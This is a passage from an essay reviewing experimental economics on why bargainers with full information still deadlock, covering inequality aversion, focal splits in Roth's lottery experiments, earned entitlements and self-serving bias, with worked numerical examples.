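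Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that the theory had little predictive power if they assumed that bargainers valued only money. The first player did better than the second whether or not the theory gave the first player an advantage. Players also rejected offers and then proposed divisions that would give them less than they had just refused, even if the other side accepted immediately. Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern in data from earlier experiments, and concluded that money did not measure what these bargainers wanted.

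Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how such a counteroffer can be sensible. Suppose the first player offers 35 out of 100, and refusing reduces the total to 25. A responder who cares only about money accepts, since he cannot get more than 25 by waiting. A responder with α = 1 would be 30 behind if he accepted, so the offer is worth 35 − 30 = 5 to him. An equal split of the remaining 25 is worth 12.5 to him, so by his own standard he is better off refusing 35 and asking for 12.5.

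We can also work out the smallest opening offer he would accept. If he does not mind being ahead, and the other player would accept almost nothing in the second round, refusing is worth about 25 to him. An opening offer of s is worth s − (100 − 2s), which reaches 25 when s is about 41.7. Envy of this strength moves the predicted opening offer from 25 to nearly 42, not far from the offers that novices made. But a first player who knew all this would offer 42 and keep 58, and they would agree in the first round. Envy again changes the offer needed for agreement, but a refusal still requires someone to misjudge that offer.

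Short-sightedness is a serious alternative to this explanation. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) used a computer display to record which information their subjects looked up, and in what order, and found that they did not look far ahead. They also had subjects bargain with computer opponents. Theories of fairness predict that people will make computers the low offers of standard theory, because nobody needs to be fair to a computer or fear that it will take offence. But offers to computers were only a little lower than offers to people. Training had a larger effect. Subjects quickly learned to reason backwards when taught, and when they then bargained with untrained subjects, offers settled about halfway between the theoretical amount and the untrained average.

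These findings concern high offers more directly than refusals, but short-sightedness could also explain some refusals. A player who has not thought about the second round may turn down 35 hoping for more, discover that only 25 remains, and have to ask for less. Such a counteroffer is therefore weaker evidence of envy than it seems. The ultimatum game avoids this problem because it has no second round.

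*Bargaining Outcomes as the Result of Coordinated Expectations* also interprets refusals in sequential bargaining, attributing them partly to mismatched expectations. The two players may begin with different ideas of what is normal and have to settle on a convention. Threats to refuse small amounts help maintain that convention, though they seem empty if only money is considered. If so, refusals should become rarer as the players' expectations converge.

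### What envy does to the bargaining range

In the earlier example, A and B have a prize of 100, and fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B on average. Suppose A cares only about its own payoff, while B has α = 1, and both know this. A fight leaves B behind by 40, so B values it at 20 − 40 = −20. A deal that gives B y is worth y − (100 − 2y) = 3y − 100 to B, so B prefers the deal to fighting if y is more than about 26.7.

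Envy raises B's minimum from 20 to 26.7. A still needs more than 60, so B's share can lie between 26.7 and 40. The bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to 13.3 but still includes the 70–30 split. If A could make a single final demand, B's envy would lower that demand from 80 to about 73. B would accept and get nearly 7 points more than it would without envy.

More envy does not change this. For any α, B's minimum is (20 + 60α)/(1 + 2α), which approaches 30 as α grows but never reaches it. At 70–30, B is 40 behind, the same as after a fight, but has 10 more. Whenever two sides divide the saved costs of fighting equally, the gap between them is the same as after a fight and both have more, so bargainers with Fehr–Schmidt preferences prefer that deal to a fight however much they mind inequality. Known inequality aversion alone therefore narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting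 but cannot eliminate it.

This calculation understates the chance of a settlement in one respect, because it uses the fight's average outcome when in fact one side wins everything. If B loses, it ends up with −10 and A with 90. If B wins, the figures are reversed. Suppose B's envy applies to these final outcomes and B doesn't mind being ahead. The fight is then worth 0.7 × (−10 − 100) + 0.3 × 90 = −50 to B, so B would accept anything above 16.7. That is a lower minimum than it would have without envy, because B hates being far behind and would probably lose the fight.

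Blount's results suggest how fairness might still produce a deadlock between parties who know everything about each other. Her responders minded inequality more when a person had chosen it. Suppose B regards losing a fight as bad luck and does not resent it, but regards an unequal demand from A as an insult, so that α = 1 applies only to the demand. The fight is then worth 20 to B, while a deal that gives B y is still worth 3y − 100, so B holds out for 40. That leaves A with 60, no more than it expects from fighting, so no deal makes both sides better off than a fight would. They fight and lose 20 between them, although each knew the other's payoffs and motives and a court would have enforced any deal.

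In an ordinary ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Both would do better with an equal split, however much the responder resents greed. So when responders refuse 16% of offers, some proposers must have asked for more than their responder would accept, either because they misjudged her or because they thought the risk was worth taking.

Resentment also doesn't fully explain why B, in our first example, would not take less than half. With α = 1 applied only to A's demands, B would settle for 40, and with α = 4 it would settle for about 47. Its minimum gets close to 50 only when α is very large. A bargainer who insists on exactly half, when its opponent would do better by fighting than by conceding that much, probably has some other reason for choosing that number.

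## Competing ideas of the obvious split

When two parties have to divide something, most people first think of splitting it in half. Suppose that B, in the opening example, does not resent a smaller share and holds out for 50 only because it expects A to settle there. A knows that a fight would bring B 20 on average, so it waits for B to accept 30. Both expectations are sensible, but A and B fight because they expect different outcomes.

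On this view, deadlock is a failure to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York City if they could not arrange it beforehand. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to an article from the American Economic Association. Schelling called an answer that stands out in this way a focal point, and its counterpart in bargaining is a focal split. But bargainers care which split they agree on, while friends who want to meet do not much mind where. If two splits stand out, each bargainer will prefer one and hope that the other bargainer goes to it.

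### Too many equilibria

The Nash demand game shows why bargainers might need a focal point. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, so the theory allows 70–30, 50–50 and 12–88, and each player has to work out which split the other has in mind.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that some equilibria waste the whole surplus. If both players demand 100, neither gains by asking for less, because only a demand of 0 would fit. The same can happen when the players get something from disagreement. If A demands 85 and B demands 45 in the opening example, neither moves, because A would have to come down to 55, which is less than the 60 it gets by fighting, or B would have to come down to 15, which is less than its 20. But such an equilibrium describes real bargainers poorly, because A's demand of 85 could succeed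 only if B asked for less than it would get by fighting.

Equilibria in which the players choose at random between two sensible demands are more plausible, and they also produce disagreement. The survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes two ways to narrow down these possibilities. One is to set principles that a reasonable outcome should satisfy, as John Nash did in 1950, and the other is to ask which outcomes stand out to the players. Nash's principles always select a single division, but focal-point reasoning may leave two or more, in which case players who reason well can still fail to agree.

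### Fifty tickets or eighty

Roth's lottery experiments, in which two players divide 100 tickets, have two obvious splits. Suppose one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5. If they want equal chances of winning, they take 50 tickets each, worth an average of $10 to the $20 player and $2.50 to the $5 player. If they want equal expected money, the $20 player takes 20 tickets and the $5 player takes 80, and each can expect $4. Both principles are easy to state and defend, but the $20 player does better under equal chances and the $5 player does better under equal money.

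We can calculate how often two careful players would disagree if they each chose once, without talking, and considered only these two splits. He asks for either 50 tickets or 20, and she asks for either 80 or 50. They disagree, and both get nothing, if he asks for 50 and she asks for 80.

He is certain to get 20 tickets if he asks for 20, but he gets 50 only when she also asks for 50. The two requests are therefore equally good for him when she asks for 50 with probability 2/5, since 50 × 2/5 = 20. She is certain to get 50 if she asks for 50, and asking for 80 is equally good for her when he asks for 20 with probability 5/8, since 80 × 5/8 = 50. So if she asks for 80 with probability 3/5 and he asks for 50 with probability 3/8, neither can do better by choosing differently. Their requests then clash with probability 3/5 × 3/8, or 22.5% of the time.

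Neither player has made a mistake or hidden anything. On average he ends up with 20 tickets and she with 50, so agreeing on either split beforehand would have left one of them better off and the other no worse off. The clash rate also depends on how far apart the splits are. With prizes of $3.75 and $1.25, equal money means 25 tickets for him and 75 for her, and the same calculation gives one clash in six. With equal prizes, both principles lead to a 50–50 split, so the players don't clash.

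This model is crude, because Roth's players could exchange messages until the deadline. But it partly meets Powell's demand for a theory of why two sides with complete information would end up in a costly equilibrium. This may happen when two splits stand out and each side prefers a different one.

### What the players knew about the prizes

Roth and Michael Malouf published an experiment in 1979 that shows how a second focal split can appear (summarised in Roth and Malouf, 1982, *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*). Players at separate terminals bargained over lottery tickets in four games, with a different opponent in each. In eleven pairs, both players saw both prizes in every game, while in eight pairs each player saw only their own.

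Two of the four games limited one player to 60 of the 100 tickets. In the two games without a limit, no pair gave one player more tickets than the other when both prizes were $1. When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75 but neither player knew the other's, the players still divided the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received about 35 more tickets than the other on average. Dividing the expected money equally would have required a gap of 50, so the average lay between equal tickets and equal expected money. The gap also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 19 tickets, compared with about 5 when the players knew only their own prizes.

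In the theorist's sense, the players had complete information in both conditions. A theorist can give each player a utility of 0 for winning nothing and 1 for winning the prize, so 70 tickets are worth 0.7 whether the prize is $5 or $500. Nash's solution therefore selects 50–50 whatever the prizes are and whoever knows them. This assumes that players care only about their own winnings. A player who minds earning less than the other needs to know both prizes to value a split, so envy could also explain why the agreements moved towards equal money.

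But seeing both prizes also gave the players more to say to each other, which might have changed how they bargained. In 1981 Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested this by stating the prizes in chips. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the design. Each player knew how many chips were in their own prize and what they were worth. In the intermediate condition, players also learned how many chips were in the other's prize, but not the chips' value, which players could not tell each other. They could make every argument about chips that earlier players had made about dollars. If the arguments available to players explained the 1979 result, the player with fewer chips should have received more tickets.

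This did not happen, although the experimenters had expected it to. Players who knew only the numbers of chips divided the tickets about equally, just as they did when they knew nothing about the other's prize. Those who also knew what the chips were worth moved towards equal money. Evidently, strangers do not treat every equality they can compute as a reason for a deal. The experiment does not show whether this is because equal money is a familiar standard and equal chips is not, as a focal-point theorist could argue, or because people care about money and not chips, as someone who attributes the result to fairness could argue.

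Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then separated the effects of what each player knew. All their games used prizes of $20 and $5. In each game, either neither player knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. For half the pairs, the instructions made it common knowledge who knew what, meaning each player knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. Players in the other pairs learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize.

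According to Roth and Schoumaker, the terms of agreement depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. This makes sense if players can use equal money as an argument, since the $5 player is the one who gains from it. Failures to agree were more frequent without common knowledge. The condition with the 33% failure rate shows how this could happen. The $5 player knew both prizes, so 80 tickets could seem the obvious share to her. The $20 player had no reason to see anything special in 80, and the $5 player did not know that he was uninformed.

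*Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) puts the disagreement rate across Roth's experiments at 10–20% and suggests that the players differed over which focal points were acceptable. The 22.5% calculated above is somewhat higher, as we would expect if messages help players coordinate, but a model with only two demands per player is too simple for this comparison to be strong evidence.

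### Where expectations come from

Roth set out this account in his 1985 chapter *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining*. He suggested that bargainers look for opening positions that they have a special reason to find credible, and that these positions shape the rest of the negotiation. In the lottery games, the $5 player's demand for 80 tickets is credible because it gives both players the same expected money. A demand for 73 has no comparable justification, although it would leave the $5 player much better off than 50 would.

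If expectations determine the outcome, an experimenter should be able to change it by changing what bargainers expect, while keeping the prizes and rules the same. Roth and Schoumaker illustrate this with a thought experiment. A man bargains many times over a sum of money, and his opponents, secretly working for the experimenter, always let him have 80% of it. You then meet him once, knowing his record, and each of you writes down a demand. If the sum is 100, asking for 20 is safe. Asking for 50 is better only if there is more than a 40% chance that he will settle for half, and his record gives you little reason to expect that.

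In their own experiment, they manipulated players' expectations and found that different expectations could sustain themselves and lead to different payoffs. A fixed dislike of unequal earnings does not easily explain this, because it would favour the same division whatever players had come to expect. A defender of the fairness theory could answer that people learn from experience what counts as fair, but then the theory also needs an account of expectations.

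A focal point need not involve a principle. Isoni and colleagues (2019) discuss the simplest form of what Schelling called tacit bargaining, in which two players have to match their choices but rank the possible matches in opposite orders. Suppose both must write "heads" or "tails". If both write heads, the first player gets 60 and the second 40, and if both write tails, the reverse. Nothing in the payoffs favours either word. But if both players think that heads comes to mind first, the second player may write it too and take 40, since insisting on tails would probably leave both with nothing. A label unrelated to the payoffs can therefore prevent a deadlock if both players notice it and each expects the other to follow it.

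### When half is not enough for one side

Roth's players always got nothing if they failed to agree. Most real bargainers have something to fall back on, and this creates a different pair of focal splits. The players can divide the whole sum equally, or they can each take their disagreement payoff and divide the rest equally. With a sum of 1 and disagreement payoffs of d₁ and d₂, an equal division of the rest gives the first player

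x₁ = ½(1 + d₁ − d₂)

Nash's solution and the other standard solutions give this answer when the players are risk-neutral. In the opening example, A should get half of 100 + 60 − 20, or 70. A's share should rise by 5 if its own disagreement payoff rises by 10 or if B's falls by 10.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that people respond to these changes only about half as strongly as theory predicts. If the disagreement payoffs are 40 and 10 out of 100, theory predicts a split of 65–35, while a response half as strong gives 57.5–42.5. The response was about 40% of the predicted level in the Nash demand game and about 60% when players could exchange proposals until a deadline. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion cannot explain such a weak response. The quantal response model, which treats departures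 from theory as errors, had mixed success at best, but a simple model of social preferences explained the main results.

In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had students in Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs by turning the letters of words into numbers for five minutes, at 15 pence a word. One player in each pair had shorter words and usually earned more. The pair then bargained over £10, knowing both disagreement payoffs. Some pairs named their demands at the same time, while others had two minutes to exchange proposals but could not send messages.

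About 38% of pairs failed to agree in the demand game, compared with 20% of pairs who could exchange proposals. In the demand game, the stronger player's disagreement payoff averaged 43% of the total and the weaker player's 25%, so an equal division of the rest, which the theory recommends, would have given them about 59% and 41%. On average, stronger players demanded 56%, slightly less than the theory recommends, and weaker players demanded 48%, considerably more. Together these averages exceed the whole. We would see this if some players had in mind an equal division of the whole and others an equal division of the rest, although we can't tell from the averages how many thought each way.

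Fairness might also explain the pull towards half, and Anbarci and Feltovich do not choose between the two explanations. The difference between the games is some evidence for focal points. When neither player had a disagreement payoff above half the total, players in the demand game responded to their bargaining positions only 27% as much as theory predicts, compared with 67% when they could exchange proposals. People have no obvious reason to dislike inequality more in one game than in the other, but players in the demand game get only one attempt, so they have more reason to choose the number a stranger is most likely to choose.

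Players agreed on equal splits much less often when one of them would have lost money by accepting half. When neither player's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total, equal splits made up 54% of the agreements in the demand game and 42% of those reached by exchanging proposals. When one player's payoff did exceed half, they made up only 5% and 8%. This counts against the story about B at the start of this section. A gets 60 from a fight and would lose by conceding half, so on this evidence few bargainers in B's position would expect A to concede it. Face-to-face bargainers may be different. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which many pairs divided the money equally even though one player could have had much more by refusing. Those players sat together and signed a joint record of their agreement, so they may have been unwilling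 to look greedy.

### When information gives people more to disagree about

Equal shares can also conflict with making the total as large as possible. In the lottery game, giving the $20 player every ticket is worth $20 on average, compared with $12.50 for dividing the tickets equally and $8 for dividing the expected money equally. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* points out that bargainers can have both equality and the largest total if nothing limits the payments between them. The lottery players, for example, could then give the $20 player every ticket and split the winnings. If payments are limited, bargainers may have to choose between equality and the largest total.

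Schroeter and Vyrastekova (2003), in *Does it take Three to Make Two Happy?*, argue that equality and efficiency can both be focal in a conflict, and that people tend to favour whichever principle pays them more. They conclude that a conflict may persist because of the information the parties have, so disclosing the facts may not settle it. Parties who do not know what a deal is worth to each other cannot compare their gains, so they cannot quarrel over the comparison.

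*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) provides evidence that this happens. Students in Valencia bargained as buyers and sellers over the prices of up to three items. For each item, the computer drew the buyer's value and the seller's cost from the whole numbers between 0 and 33. An item was worth trading only if its value was higher than its cost, and the difference was the surplus. After the first minute, bargaining had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds. Some players knew only their own values or costs, while others also knew those of the other side.

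| Surplus on the item | Agreement, own figures only | Agreement, everything known |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 57% | 81% |
| More than 15 | 91% | 79% |
| All items with a surplus | 76% | 82% |

The rationalist account of private information predicts the result in the first row. When the surplus is small, a buyer who understates her value or a seller who overstates his cost can easily rule out every price that both would accept, so revealing the figures helps. When the surplus was large, revealing the figures lowered agreement by 12 percentage points, although in theory it should do no harm. Players captured between 75% and 82% of the available surplus in every condition, with no significant difference between those who knew both sides' figures and those who knew only their own.

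An example that Bochet and colleagues use for another purpose suggests how information could do harm. An item is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. The buyer offers 12, the seller asks for 20, and they settle halfway, at 16. Meeting halfway was the most common way of narrowing a gap in this experiment, and such offers were more likely to succeed in every condition. If the seller knows only his own cost, he sees that he earns 6 and that the buyer met him halfway. If he also knows what the item is worth to the buyer, he sees that the buyer gains 14 and that the 20 he asked for would have given each of them 10. He can then choose between two midpoints, 16 between the offers and 20 between the value and the cost.

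After the bargaining, Bochet and colleagues measured each player's willingness to take risks and had the players play an ultimatum game. Among players who knew the total surplus, agreement was less likely when they were more willing to take risks, or when one of them had claimed more than half in the ultimatum game. Neither trait mattered much when players knew only their own figures. The smallest offer a player would accept did not predict failure, even though 56% of the players had insisted on exactly half. Two people who both insist on half can agree. The disagreements came from pairs in which somebody wanted more, so a strong shared norm of equal division may prevent more deadlocks than it causes.

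### Why not talk it over?

Schelling's students had to rely on an obvious meeting place, Grand Central Station, only because they could not talk to each other. Fearon set coordination failure aside for a similar reason. If deadlock is a coordination problem, a few minutes of free conversation should solve it.

Conversation is less useful when the two sides want to coordinate on different outcomes. In the lottery game, the $5 player can announce that she will ask for 80 tickets. She loses nothing by saying so, and she wants the other player to believe it even if she is ready to take 50. He knows this, and can just as easily announce that he will insist on 50. The announcements tell each player which split the other prefers, which they could have guessed from the prizes, but not which of them will give way.

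Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which 30 pairs bargained face to face and all reached a deal. But 20 of those pairs were dividing a dollar, where equal division had no serious rival. The other ten divided 60 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other, so they could have split either the chips or the money equally. All ten split the money equally, with 40 chips for one player and 20 for the other. Even if such pairs normally failed to agree 15% of the time, all ten would agree about one time in five. The result suggests that conversation helps, but the sample is too small to show that it prevents disagreement. Sitting at the same table may also have made the players reluctant to appear greedy, as it perhaps did in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment.

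Roth's subjects could type almost anything they liked to an anonymous partner, and 10–20% of their bargains still failed. In Aberdeen, pairs who could exchange proposals failed about half as often as pairs who named their demands once, as we would expect if part of the problem is guessing what the other player has in mind. But one pair in five still failed, and most of them did not run out of time in the middle of an exchange. Two-thirds of the bargainers who reached no agreement made no proposal in the last 30 seconds, although any earlier proposals from the other side were still on their screens to accept. By then they had usually had a minute and a half to find out what the other side wanted. A player who has seen the other's number and still won't accept it may expect the other to give in first, or may think the other has no right to ask for so much.

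## Conflicting entitlements

In the opening example, B may believe it is entitled to half, perhaps because the two sides once agreed to share equally, and so hold out for 50. A may believe just as firmly that the stronger side should get more. On this view, they deadlock because neither will give up what it believes it is entitled to.

A bargainer who feels entitled to a certain share need not dislike inequality. Someone who did most of the work may want a 70–30 split and feel cheated by an equal one. A sense of entitlement is also more than a guess about where the other side will settle. If A demands 70 and B holds out for 50 because it expects A to concede, proof that A never will should bring B down to 30. But if B believes it has a right to half, it will take the same proof only as evidence that A intends to wrong it.

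### Earned claims on a smaller budget

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, gave both bargainers an earned claim and then cut the money available to pay them. Forty-five pairs of students in Vienna played the heads of two departments in one firm. The better scorer on a general-knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points of the firm's salary budget of 2,490, and the other player earned a claim to the remaining 830. Each pair then rolled two dice, with a 1/12 chance that the firm would pay both claims. Otherwise the budget fell to 2,050 points, and the players had 15 minutes to agree on a division by exchanging proposals and messages by computer. If they failed, each got only the show-up fee.

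The claims now exceeded the budget by 440 points. They gave neither player any bargaining power. Winners and losers of the quiz could make the same moves and had the same disagreement payoff of zero, so the standard solutions would give each half the budget.

Just before bargaining, each player stated in private what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, winners thought they should get 64.0% of the budget, and losers thought the winners should get 61.6%. The most common answer was two-thirds, which matches the ratio of the original claims. When players reached agreement, winners received 60.5% on average, and only 11% of the agreements were equal splits. Most losers evidently felt obliged to accept less than half. Agreement is easier when both sides recognise an entitlement in this way.

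Although the averages do not show it, in 23 of the 45 pairs the shares that the two players thought fair for themselves added up to more than the budget. When these pairs reached a deal, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 seconds for the other pairs. Players who thought they deserved more also opened with higher demands, although the correlation was statistically significant only for losers. Players made smaller and later concessions when their judgements of fairness were further apart.

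The evidence on deadlock is weaker. Seven pairs failed to agree, or 16% of those bargaining for real money. Judging by Gächter and Riedl's average bargaining times, 19 of the 23 pairs with incompatible views reached a deal, about the same proportion as among the other pairs (18 of 22). First offers were about twice as far apart in the pairs that failed as in the others. Because first offers reflected fairness judgements, Gächter and Riedl infer an indirect link between those judgements and deadlock. They also found that failed pairs conceded less, but their measure counts accepting an offer as a full concession, so the pairs that agreed were bound to score higher.

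Winning a quiz does not always give people a sense of entitlement that changes how they bargain. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments, with a total of more than 1,250 participants, that did not reproduce the well-known finding that proposers offer less when they have earned their role. Those proposers had earned the right to make an offer, whereas the Vienna winners had earned a stated sum, which may be easier for both sides to recognise as owed to someone.

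### Two principles and one total

Most of the Vienna students seem to have accepted the principle that the better performer should get more. *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2014) uses a model to show that two bargainers who both care strongly about fairness may fail to agree if they have different views of what is fair.

Suppose that A has produced 70 of a total of 100 and B has produced 30. A thinks that people should receive what they contributed and claims 70. B is an egalitarian and claims 50. The claims add up to 120, but A and B can still agree if each will accept somewhat less than a fair share. A simple version of such a model gives a share x the value

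U = x − w(m − x)²

to a bargainer who considers m fair. The weight w measures how much unfairness matters, and no deal is worth 0. Because the shortfall is squared, falling 10 points short hurts four times as much as falling 5 short.

If w is 0.1 for both, a 60–40 split is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A would accept anything above about 48 and B anything above about 32, so many deals are acceptable to both. If w is 1, the same split is worth 60 − 100 = −40 to A and 40 − 100 = −60 to B. A now needs at least 62 and B at least 43, which add up to 105, more than the 100 available. No acceptable deal remains once w reaches about 0.5 for both.

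A and B can reach this deadlock even when they know each other's principles and weights exactly, because they can still prefer no deal to any division. Both would earn more from a 60–40 split, but neither wants it. Under the inequality aversion discussed earlier, both would always prefer an equal split to nothing.

A strong sense of fairness does not cause disagreement if both sides hold the same principle. Two egalitarians will agree on 50–50 and two believers in contribution on 70–30, however large w is. If A is the egalitarian and B believes in contribution, A claims 50 and B claims 30, which leaves 20 unclaimed. The claims conflict only when each side holds the principle that gives it more. That would happen in one pair out of four if a coin toss decided each person's principle, and in every pair if everyone adopted the more profitable one.

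*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis which suggests that people lean towards the principle that favours them. Subjects considered two workers, one who had worked 7 hours and received $25, and one who had worked 10 hours. Those who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker thought that worker should get $35.24 on average, close to the $35.71 that the same hourly rate would give. Those who imagined themselves as the 7-hour worker thought the 10-hour worker should get $30.29, about halfway between equal pay and the same hourly rate.

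The model works only if people are very stubborn. With w at 1, B refuses 42 of 100 points and gets nothing, whereas most responders in ultimatum games accept offers of that size. The Vienna pairs that settled despite incompatible views also suggest that most people will accept less than they think they deserve.

### One case file, read from two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which subjects, unlike Messick and Sentis's, had to bargain. One subject played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and another played the defendant. Both read the same case file. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others learned them afterwards. The pairs who learned their roles first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness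 in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and describe their results as largely in line with the original ones.

By the time they bargained, the subjects in both groups had read the whole file and knew their roles. They had the same facts and the same reasons to bluff. The groups differed only in whether subjects knew their roles while reading the file. Neither side had private facts about the case, so such facts cannot explain why one group settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. For example, a reader who already knows that she is the plaintiff may give more weight to a witness who helps her.

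This is a problem for Fearon's assumption that both sides recognise a true probability of winning. If two careful people draw different conclusions from the same file, each should wonder whether they have misread it, but people who think that only the other side is biased will not wonder this.

*Creating Convergence* tested a remedy, which was to have bargainers list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Forty-nine pairs of business students received the same 27-page file, and about half the pairs had to make the list. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, with sealed offers every five minutes. Every five minutes without a settlement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. If they never settled, the plaintiff received what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file.

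| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

With one round left, failing to settle costs each side another $5,000. A plaintiff who expects an award of $40,000 will therefore accept anything above $35,000, and a defendant who expects $20,000 will pay up to $25,000, so no settlement suits both. At that stage, the two sides can settle only if their predictions are less than $10,000 apart. Among pairs who made no list, the average gap was more than twice that.

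At the start, though, the same two people faced six rounds of fees, or $30,000 each. The plaintiff should have accepted anything above $10,000, and the defendant should have paid up to $50,000. Even the pairs who never settled, whose predictions differed by $41,800 on average, usually had room at the start for a deal that both sides should have preferred to fighting to the end. Optimism about the judge does not fully explain why they didn't settle then. They may also have expected the other side to change its mind, or thought it wrong to pay so much or accept so little.

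The instructions may also have encouraged settlement by warning subjects that disputants are often surprised when the judge's ruling is worse than they expected, which sounds like advice to settle. But a warning alone may not be enough. When Babcock and colleagues simply told disputants about the bias in earlier work, neither the size of the bias nor the settlement rate changed. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

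Other bargaining experiments show a self-serving bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators facing a costly strike were biased in their own favour when judging what outcome was fair. Legal training does not seem to prevent this bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students representing one side made self-serving judgements of fairness.

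The bias was much smaller in Vienna, where the average winner and the average loser differed by only 2.4 percentage points over what was fair. One possible reason is that the Vienna students had two earned claims to consider, while the litigants had 27 pages of testimony to search for support for their own side.

### When overconfident partners agreed

If people judge fair shares partly by how much they think they contributed, making them overestimate their contributions should cause more deadlocks. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021) tested this with 190 subjects in Lausanne. Half took an easy quiz and half a hard one. People tend to overrate their standing on easy tasks, because they forget that others find them easy too, and to underrate it on hard ones. Subjects who took the easy quiz overrated themselves relative to their partners by about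 two places in a group of 24, and those who took the hard one underrated themselves by a similar amount.

Each pair then bargained for up to ten minutes over 39 Swiss francs if their average rank in the quiz was good, or 20 if it was not. The players knew the total and which of them had done better, but not by how much. Before bargaining, each stated what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The table shows the sum of the shares that the two partners thought fair for themselves. A sum above 100% means that they could not both get the share they thought fair.

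| Quiz | Total to divide | Sum of fair shares | Failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 francs | 115% | 28% |
| Easy | 39 francs | 116% | 0% |
| Hard | 20 francs | 106% | 5% |
| Hard | 39 francs | 109% | 4% |

Overall, 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal after the easy quiz and 4% after the hard one, a difference that is only weakly significant (p = 0.076). As expected, the easy quiz produced a larger clash of entitlements. But the clash was almost the same whether pairs had 20 or 39 francs to divide, while all seven failures after the easy quiz came from the 25 pairs with 20 francs. All 22 overconfident pairs with 39 francs reached a deal, and more than half of them split the money equally.

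One possible explanation is that people insist on their rights when doing so costs them little. A player who refuses an equal split gives up 10 francs when the total is 20 and 19.50 when it is 39. But low stakes alone did not cause deadlock, since only one of the 20 pairs with 20 francs failed to agree after the hard quiz. Colzani and Santos-Pinto emphasise that overconfident players with the small total conceded least, an average of 6% of the total compared with 16% for those with the large total. However, these averages count everyone who failed to agree as conceding zero. Leaving those players out raises the 6% to about 8.5%, which is similar to the figures after the hard quiz. The large concessions by overconfident players with 39 francs are more unusual.

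Colzani and Santos-Pinto describe an earlier experiment by Karagözoğlu and Riedl in which conflicting claims also did not prevent agreement. Pairs who did not know which partner had performed better tended to split their joint earnings equally. Pairs who did know took longer and reached unequal deals, but none failed to agree.

### Are the claims only talk?

A sceptic can say that bargainers appeal to fairness because it sounds better than asking for more money. On this view, claiming an entitlement is a tactic, and something else causes the deadlock.

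Some of it is clearly a tactic. The Vienna winners who made the first offer privately thought that 66.7% was fair but asked for 71.6%. Losers who went first thought the winner should have 61.1% but offered 52.4%. Both groups exaggerated, but their private views of what was fair also differed. The losers' private answers are hard to explain as tactics, because nobody else in the experiment would see them and most losers still said that they deserved less than half. Losers also sent their opponents 28 messages about fairness, and in 13 of them they argued for an unequal division because the winner had performed better.

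Private answers can still be insincere or careless when nothing depends on them. Neither Gächter and Riedl nor Colzani and Santos-Pinto paid subjects for their fairness judgements, and it is not obvious how they could have, since no arbitrator had made a ruling to compare them with. *Creating Convergence* comes closer to an incentive test. Its subjects also gave an unpaid opinion about a fair settlement, but they earned money or points towards their grade if they came close to predicting the judge's award. A plaintiff who exaggerated her prediction would only have reduced her own chance of a reward, yet plaintiffs who had not listed their weaknesses still predicted much higher awards than defendants did. The Lausanne subjects also earned money for accurate guesses about their quiz ranks and still misjudged them. These results are good evidence that people sincerely hold self-serving beliefs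 about facts. But what a plaintiff believes a judge will award can differ from what she believes she deserves. She could expect $40,000 from the judge while thinking that justice required twice as much.

Gächter and Riedl's control experiment raises another doubt about what the private answers measure. They asked 22 more pairs for their fairness judgements before the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. The average answers were about the same as in the main experiment, but they no longer predicted how individuals bargained. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people become committed to a view of fairness once they know which side they are on. Players in the main experiment may instead have already decided what to ask for and then described it as fair.

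In the main experiment, winners who privately thought they deserved more also earned more on average, even counting failures to agree as zero. A bargainer who only pretended to feel entitled to more might do just as well, provided the other side believed it.

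## Deadlock between fully informed strategists

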